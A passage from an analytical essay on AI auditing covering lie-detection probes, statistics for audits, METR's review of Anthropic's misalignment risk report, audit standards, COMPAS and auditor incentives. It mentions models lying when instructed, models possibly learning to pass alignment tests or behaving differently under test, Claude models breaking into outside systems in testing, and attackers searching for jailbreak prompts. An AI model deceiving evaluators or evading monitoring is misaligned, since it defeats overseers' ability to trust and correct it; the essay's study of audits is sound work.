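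The researchers tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the hidden layers averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe given one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. A probe given both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Adding more layers barely improved the score, except on one of the four models.

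The most important result for anyone reading an audit report is that the same probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data often made the result worse, and on one kind of lie so did more access, probably because the probe had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor could report a score of 0.99 in good faith and still miss most of a kind of deception that nobody had thought to include.

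These experiments qualify Casper and colleagues' argument more than they refute it. They give access only up to activations, so they do not cover fine-tuning, searching with the weights or inspecting training data, which are the main reasons for wanting deep access. The classifiers were also tiny, with five inputs each, and the probes were trained on over a thousand models whose true answers the researchers knew, a collection real auditors do not have. But the paper makes a good case that a law or contract should specify queries and computing power along with access, and set all three according to the question the audit has to answer.

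### How many cases are enough

For a claim about selection rates, an auditor can work out the necessary amount of data in advance. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. Chance alone produces some difference in any sample, so the auditor has to choose how often to tolerate two kinds of mistake. A significance level of 5 per cent means that if the true rates were equal, the test would wrongly report a difference 5 per cent of the time. A power of 80 per cent means that if the true rates are 50 and 40, the test will detect the difference 80 per cent of the time. The usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

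n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With 0.5 and 0.4 this gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 men and 385 women.

The retailer in the first section interviewed 20 per cent of its male applicants and 12 per cent of its female ones. Detecting a gap of that size reliably takes about 326 people per group, and the retailer had 500. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Telling 50 per cent from 45 takes about 1,560 people per group. With only 60 per group, an auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 24 percentage points or more. Many employers will have fewer than 60 applicants from some ethnic groups, and a report of "no statistically significant difference" for those groups may mean only that the auditor had too few people to find one.

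Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent trials of a chatbot and sees no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3000 = 0.1 per cent

The true failure rate may be far lower than 0.1 per cent, or even zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate that high. If people use the chatbot ten million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To lower the upper bound to ten failures a day, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. Running that many may be feasible if a computer can grade the answers, but it would hardly be practical if a doctor had to read each one.

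Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, and test cases seldom are. Someone who needs 3,000 prompts will often write 30 and have software produce 100 variations of each. If the chatbot handles one variation well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each extra one adds little information. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

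where m is the number of variations per prompt and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even with ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 prompts are worth about 275. The upper bound rises to roughly 1.1 per cent, or 110,000 possible failures a day. Applicants in a hiring audit can also be less independent than they look, for example if one agency sent in 200 of them with CVs in the same format.

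Test cases should also resemble real use. Test writers tend to produce short, tidy prompts in English, while customers write in other languages and carry on conversations for hours. The tested system may differ from the released one. For example, the Claude models that broke into outside systems were running, as is standard for such tests, without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. A system may also behave differently when it is being tested.

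Deliberate misuse is even harder to sample, because an attacker keeps trying prompts until one works rather than drawing them at random. The attacker can then share that prompt with others. A failure rate of one in a million among ordinary users gives little assurance if someone needs only an afternoon to find a prompt that works. Searching for such prompts with access to the model's weights is most useful here, because it comes closest to what a determined attacker would do.

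### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary so much in access and effort that readers need a way to tell a light check from a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
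| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Frontier AI generally, as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Developers closest to the state of the art, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions on trust than at AAL-2 | Risks across the full range of relevant systems and processes | Pilots only, as it is not yet feasible |
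| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Later pilots, as it is not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 in January 2026 as the best of current practice. At that level, an auditor who finds no problem has to add "if what the company told us is true", and only AAL-4 fully removes that condition. For example, an auditor working from Anthropic's first list could not have known about the fourth break-in by Claude, even though Anthropic did not intend to hide it.

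A higher level takes more time as well as more access. Frequent updates can make even a thorough audit obsolete, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture in depth at intervals, and again after a new release or a serious incident, while automated checks would run continuously on the parts that change fastest.

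The scale would help insurers and customers, who could ask for a level without understanding the method. It could also mislead them, because a company might advertise an AAL-2 audit of one narrow question as if it covered everything. METR's audit, which took weeks inside Anthropic, probably came closer to AAL-2 in depth than most audits do, but it tested only one set of monitors.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

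Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the dangers posed by the company's own models. One section covers misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument in that section rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can exercise covertly, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about. The company rated the overall risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, notes that the rating was "very low" in the previous report.

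In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic checked the text.

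Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because training had made them trustworthy or safeguards would stop them. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk had there been one.

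This makes METR's agreement with the "low" rating much weaker than it sounds. Somebody who hears only about the agreement might assume that METR had checked the safeguards and found them adequate. A judgement based on limited capability also stops being valid as models improve, and the next model may need an argument that Anthropic has not yet made.

METR became more worried after seeing material withheld from the public. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the published one, and after reading them Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring, which was central to its case, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Confidential evidence can therefore increase outsiders' concerns, although they often assume it would reassure them.

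METR's reviews of another part of the same report show a similar pattern. In February, Anthropic claimed that the risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had much more access for the August report, including to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

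*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It stated that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two, but that the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the figure was so close to two.

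Better access would not solve every problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing such risks is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A company may report good results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the model to pass them. On this view, METR's main problem in October was the state of the science, and a longer visit would have helped only partly. That is probably right about misalignment but less true of the speed-up in research, where METR could do a calculation once it had the numbers.

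### Secrecy and secure access

Companies have good reasons to withhold some material from auditors. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without its safeguards, and a detailed account of where monitoring fails would help people evade it. Competitors could also learn from training methods. Risks exist even without white-box access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary queries to work out features of a model's design, extract its training data or get around its safeguards.

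The usual answer is to let auditors see sensitive material without taking it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, as companies already allow financial auditors and potential buyers to do. For information too sensitive for that, they propose that an AI system analyse it and give the auditor a summary, although the auditor would have to establish that the summary was accurate. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards together could keep the risks of deep access small.

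Anthropic has begun to try this on a larger scale. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. This access goes well beyond reading a report, but such close contact raises questions about independence, and the team can run tests that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat. The EconoTimes article also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who cautions that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

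These arrangements largely answer the objection that auditors would leak secrets. They help readers much less, because the more confidential an auditor's evidence is, the less of it anyone else can examine. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a sound safety reason, but it also matches Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the redactions.

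METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise. Such a statement reveals almost none of a company's secrets and shows readers how much they are taking on trust, so there is little excuse for leaving it out of an audit report.

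A veto over publication is worse than a right to redact, even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed to be published and cannot tell how many it blocked. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. If a regulator had both versions of Anthropic's August report, it could at least check whether the public version fairly represented the full one.

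## The standards and criteria an audit applies

Even an auditor with full access to a company's files needs criteria for judging what they contain. The retailer's hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.6. One auditor could fail the tool under a rule that the ratio must reach 0.8. Another could pass it under a rule that the vendor must measure the ratio and record its response. A third, whose criteria cover only data security, would not mention the ratio. All three auditors could be competent, and the vendor could call its tool "audited" after any of these audits.

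Researchers have proposed many criteria and agree on few. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, an August 2026 review, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of those, 65.5 per cent proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, and fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents covered 33 qualities. Each document covered seven on average, and one covered 18. Fairness, lack of bias and non-discrimination count as separate qualities.

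These figures describe research papers better than commercial practice. The reviewers searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, less than a year after the main standard for managing AI came out, and they excluded the texts of international standards. The share that cites a standard has probably risen since. A company that wants an audit today can choose from several standards, which cover quite different things.

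| Standard | Subject | What a favourable result asserts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The organisation runs a management system that meets the standard | How well any model performs |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | The body is competent to do such audits | Whether it did a particular audit well |
| ISAE 3000 | Assurance engagements other than audits of past accounts | The evidence supports a conclusion under stated criteria | Whether other criteria would have led to a different conclusion |
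| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over its information systems | The controls were suitable and, in a Type 2 report, worked over a period | Usually, whether an AI system's outputs are right or fair |
| European harmonised standards, in preparation | High-risk AI products | The product meets technical requirements for its intended purpose | Other uses of the product |
| NIST AI RMF | How an organisation handles AI risks | Nothing official, because NIST offers no certificate | Any outside check, unless the company arranges one |

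### One ISO/IEC 42001 certification

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, the vendor of the hiring tool would need an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews.

The vendor starts by defining the scope, which might be the whole company or only the team behind the CV-scoring product. It assesses its risks and decides how to treat them. Then it writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out any of the 38 in the standard's annex. One of these controls requires the vendor to define and document how it verifies its systems and what criteria it uses, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy or maximum bias.

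The certification body then audits the vendor in two stages. Its auditors first read the documents to see whether the vendor is ready, then interview staff and sample records to check that people do what the documents describe. Suppose the vendor's own procedure is to compute the impact ratio before every release and to get written approval from the head of product for any result below 0.8. The auditors ask for the latest record, which shows a ratio of 0.6, a signed approval with reasons, and a date for another review in six months.

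The auditors can conclude that the vendor followed its procedure. If the approval were missing, they would record a nonconformity and the vendor would have to deal with it. They do not have to run the model or recompute the ratio in either case. The certification body grants a certificate for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The certificate that a retailer sees does not include the figure of 0.6.

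A strict auditor would make this harder for the vendor. The standard requires organisations to consider how their systems affect individuals, so the auditor should question any approval given without considering women's chances of an interview. But the auditor would still be judging the vendor's reasoning about the model, and could complete the audit without discovering that the tool was bad at identifying good employees.

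There is still a reasonable case for certifying management, because a working procedure for catching faults carries over from one version of a model to the next, and a test result may not. But this case assumes that good procedures lead to good systems, which has not been proven. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that examines both, using interviews to assess the process, and using data, models and test results to assess the outcomes. It was tried on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The paper relies on the "widely accepted premise" that processes shape how systems behave, and acknowledges that proving it would take long studies across many fields. Until someone does those studies, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is decent evidence that somebody at the vendor is responsible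 for managing bias, but weak evidence that the bias is small.

ISO/IEC 42006, released on 7 July 2025 (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025), applies to bodies that certify AI management systems. EVS, Estonia's standards organisation, explains in *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) that it adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It should stop a firm that knows only factory quality control from certifying AI developers, but it does not turn certification audits into tests of AI systems. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* calls the standard a valuable but narrow step and argues that ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 alone cannot give the level of assurance the EU AI Act requires.

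### Accountants' reports

ISAE 3000 is an international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions. It governs how they plan the work, gather evidence and word the conclusion, but it does not supply the criteria. Those can come from a law, an industry body or the client, as long as they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers.

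An accountant can give two levels of assurance under ISAE 3000. Reasonable assurance requires enough testing to support a direct opinion, for example that the vendor calculated its bias figures correctly in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest the figures are wrong, which a hurried buyer could easily mistake for a direct opinion.

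The buyer also needs to know which claim the opinion covers. Suppose the vendor states publicly that its tool's impact ratio is 0.6 and asks an accountant to examine that statement. A favourable opinion would mean that the ratio is 0.6. If the vendor had instead stated that the tool meets a minimum of 0.8, the same evidence would require an adverse opinion.

SOC 2 is an American report that many business customers request from software vendors. The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, writes the criteria, and licensed accountants use them to assess controls over a company's information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the controls at one moment, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, typically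 several months, which makes it much harder to prepare for at short notice.

BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance* describes the SOC 2 Type 2 report of Voltaire, an AI company that handles claims data for insurers. Its chief executive, Yo Sub Kwon, said the report validated the platform's security, availability and confidentiality, which matter to an insurer that sends Voltaire medical details. Kwon did not list processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That category would matter more to someone whose claim the software misreads, although it was not written with language models in mind either.

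The SOC 2 criteria may soon change. The AICPA published a draft update in October, and *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027. The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

### Product standards and voluntary frameworks

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting harmonised standards that will detail the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These standards will come closest to addressing the question a rejected job applicant would ask, because they concern the product itself.

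Providers who follow the standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, but a favourable assessment will probably not mean that a system met a universal pass mark. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the level and how it measured it. The same rules apply to exam grading and credit scoring, and an error rate that is tolerable in one could be disastrous in the other, so the provider will have to choose and justify many of the thresholds. The assessment also concerns the purpose the provider intended. If the provider designed a tool to rank applicants for warehouse jobs and the retailer uses it to pick managers, the assessment gives little assurance about that use.

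NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023, groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations can use as much of it as they like. Kim and colleagues class it, along with ISO/IEC 42001, as guidance mainly for internal use. If a company says it is "aligned with NIST", a buyer cannot tell from that phrase alone whether it went through every item with an outside auditor or only held a workshop. An auditor can still use the framework as a list of things to ask about, provided that the auditor and the client agree in advance what a sufficient answer would be.

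### Adding technical tests: AIUC-1

None of these standards requires an outsider to attack an AI agent and see what it does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to fill that gap. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC tests the agent and repeats the technical tests every quarter, while an outside firm examines the audited company's controls once a year. BSI, a certification firm that does this work, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

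In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1. A buyer would learn both how a vendor protects customer data and how its agent behaved under attack. The Journal of Accountancy describes the offering as a pilot and expects the full launch in early 2027, so nobody can judge it by its results yet.

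AIUC-1 itself has a short record. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its agents, aIQ Capture, had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. According to CFO Dive, the agent interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and turns their expertise into notes that colleagues can use with clients. KPMG already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covered its management of AI, while the AIUC-1 tests covered one product.

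Even if all 900 tests were independent and the system passed every one, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true failure rate would be about 0.33 per cent. The bound for any one kind of failure is weaker, because the tests were divided among several kinds, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads). KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk.

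Zeltser points to some gaps in AIUC-1. It does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A vendor can also satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone, so AIUC-1 has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001 in the areas where tests are hardest to design. Zeltser recommends that buyers ask which model versions the audit covered and request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

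AIUC's own position is more troubling because it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Its founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That argument is fair for harms that lead to claims, such as a leak of customer data, but much weaker for an agent that gives slightly worse service to people with foreign names, since few of them would know, let alone claim. Working with accountants may help somewhat. According to a public comment to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, AICPA rules require an accountant who gives assurance to be independent "in both fact and appearance". But that rule applies to the accountant who signs the report, and AIUC would still have written the tests.

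### Why two competent audits of COMPAS disagreed

Even with better tests, someone still has to decide what counts as passing. For example, in 2016 ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, drew opposite conclusions about the tool from the same records.

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whose later arrests it tracked for two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. These percentages are the tool's false positive rate (FPR) for each group.

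Northpointe's researchers started from the people the tool had flagged. Of these, 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants reoffended. These percentages are the tool's positive predictive value (PPV) for each group, the share of flagged people who reoffended. Because the two values were close, a judge could read a high score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race, and Northpointe concluded that the tool was fair.

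The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why both sets of figures could be correct. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend, and let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The relation follows from counting people. In a group of N, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying these two numbers gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing by N × (1 − p), the number who did not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

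Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 for each of two groups of 1,200 people. The groups differ only in their reoffending rate, which is 50 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Correctly flagged (65 per cent of them) | 390 | 312 |
| Wrongly flagged | 260 | 208 |
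| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43 per cent | 29 per cent |

This tool would pass an audit that uses Northpointe's criterion, because a flag is right 60 per cent of the time in both groups, but it would fail one that uses ProPublica's, because an innocent person in group A is about one and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. An auditor could also apply the impact ratio from hiring and count people who aren't flagged as selected. The tool leaves 550 people unflagged in group A and 680 in group B, which gives a ratio of 0.81, just above the 0.8 that US employment regulators have long used as a rule of thumb.

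The vendor cannot adjust the tool to meet every criterion. If it set the false positive rate at 36 per cent and kept the false negative rate at 35 per cent for both groups, a flag would be right 64 per cent of the time in group A but only 55 per cent in group B, so the tool would fail Northpointe's criterion. When base rates differ, no imperfect tool that flags anyone correctly can equalise the PPV and both error rates across the groups.

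More accurate prediction shrinks the problem. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates in the example would be 10 and 6.7 per cent, a gap of about 3 points instead of 14. But predictions of people's behaviour over two years are rarely that accurate, and courts have to decide what to do with the tools they have.

The base rates are also disputable. COMPAS's critics and its maker could observe only arrests, and the police do not catch everyone who commits a crime. If officers patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, more of its members will appear to reoffend. That group's measured PPV will then be too high, since some flags will count as correct only because of the extra policing. An auditor who accepts arrests as the outcome could therefore favour one side before computing any rate.

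### Who should choose the criterion

Choosing between ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria is a value judgement. The false positive rate matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended and may sit in jail because of a score. The false negative rate matters to people whom a released defendant goes on to harm. A judge mainly needs a given score to indicate the same risk for everyone. More data would make the estimates of these rates more precise but would not settle which rates should be equal across groups.

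The company under audit often chooses the criteria. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks a vendor against test criteria that the vendor wrote, and a SOC 2 auditor tests controls that the client designed. An opinion piece in Accounting Today objects that AI standards are voluntary and written together with the institutions under assessment, and argues that proper verification needs a standard set by someone else. Companies' knowledge of their own systems is a good reason to consult them about how to measure false positives, since a committee without them might ask for measurements nobody can make. But it does little to justify letting them decide how many false positives are acceptable.

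Compact leaves it largely to the auditor to pick the criteria relevant to each system and apply them with professional judgement. To keep audits consistent, it recommends that organisations start from recognised frameworks, explain how they selected their criteria, and involve people from several disciplines. This works well for technical matters, such as how to test a credit model for stability, but it gives auditors no special authority over fairness. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics, but that would not give them this authority either. Training in evidence and sampling does not qualify auditors to decide, for example, how many harmless people a court may treat as dangerous in order to prevent one crime.

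A legislature, or another public body that voters can hold to account, should set the criteria for a tool that courts use, after hearing from defendants and victims as well as vendors. Legislatures are slow and may pick a measure because it is easy to count. They could reduce these problems by deciding only which errors matter and how large a gap to tolerate, and leaving the methods of measurement to standards bodies, which can revise them more often. A private employer has more freedom to set its own criteria, within discrimination law, but the applicants it rejects have no say in them.

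Whoever chooses the criterion, the auditor should publish more than the result under it. Every rate in the COMPAS dispute can be calculated from four counts per group: the people correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly cleared and wrongly cleared. These counts fit in one small table. A defence lawyer could then use the table to calculate the false positive rates, and a judge could use it to see how often a high score proves right.

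## Who pays the auditor and how that changes the findings

A table of error counts is useful only if the auditor counted honestly. The company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the auditor again, so an auditor who reports a fault may lose a customer.

### How a client can influence the result

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool asks two firms for a quote. One would charge €40,000 to recompute the selection rates from the retailer's logs. The other would charge €15,000 and accept the vendor's own figures. The cheaper audit is less likely to find the impact ratio of 0.6. If the vendor chooses it, the thorough firm loses business and may cut its testing to compete. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) warns of this race to the bottom.

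The vendor can also narrow the audit's scope. If it asks only for the test with men's and women's names on identical CVs, the tool will pass. Faveri and Auld cite the inspection company TÜV India, which audited a factory in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh before the building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 workers. The code of conduct behind the audit did not cover whether the building was structurally sound.

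Once the work begins, the auditor knows that next year's contract depends on the vendor's goodwill and that other vendors may hear how strict the auditor is. This can affect the findings even if nobody offers a bribe.

The vendor may also control publication, which can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose an audit with a small sample would wrongly pass a biased tool 20 per cent of the time. A vendor that commissions three such audits, each with its own sample, has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one favourable report, and it can withhold any unfavourable ones. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software, as a case where the client's control of publication distorted the reporting.

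Even an auditor that takes no company fees, such as a charity, can depend on a company for access to its models. Brundage and colleagues point out that organisations that test frontier models need the developers' cooperation to see the next model, and may feel pressure to soften their criticism.

A separate conflict arises when auditors check their own work. If a consultancy designs the vendor's procedure for measuring bias and audits it a year later, any flaw it finds is its own mistake. Changing who pays would not help, so the usual remedy is a ban. India's environmental audit rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) bar auditors from checking work that they or their firm did for the same project. Such a ban excludes some of the people who know the system best, which is a loss in a field with few experts.

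### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these incentives change findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the firm.

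Audit teams had to be technically qualified and renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

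In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each plant in this group an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

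In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers computed

gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

and averaged the gaps into a single score, where zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

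The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gas, but 59 per cent exceeded it in the repeat readings. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19 per cent in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

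The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year were less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new rules placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat checks.

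Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that ran the project. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a severe penalty was likely to follow. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

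Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped under the new rules just when the reforms began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise that change. About 30 per cent of plants filed no audit under either system, and paying auditors differently could not fix that. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people who repeat their readings.

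Gujarat kept only part of the package's payment system. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors at random since 2015 and that plants pay a fixed fee. India's 2025 national rules also require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines, and Mongabay India (2025) notes that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. A fixed fee probably removes much of that conflict, because a plant that can't choose its auditor or negotiate the fee has little leverage. The plant could still offer a bribe, so the repeat checks matter.

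### Which parts would work for AI

Most of the Gujarat package could work for hiring tools. Many employers use them, and a second team can recalculate selection rates fairly cheaply. A repeat check using the retailer's logs could be more exact than one in Gujarat, where emissions might change between the two visits.

Repeat checks deter cheating best when each auditor has many clients. Suppose a regulator repeats 20 per cent of audits at random and a repeat always exposes a false report. The chance of catching an auditor who falsifies n reports is

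1 − 0.8ⁿ

The chance is 89 per cent with ten false reports but only 36 per cent with two. Few companies train frontier models, so an auditor of such models may have only two clients, and a regulator would have to repeat a much larger share of the audits to reach the same chance.

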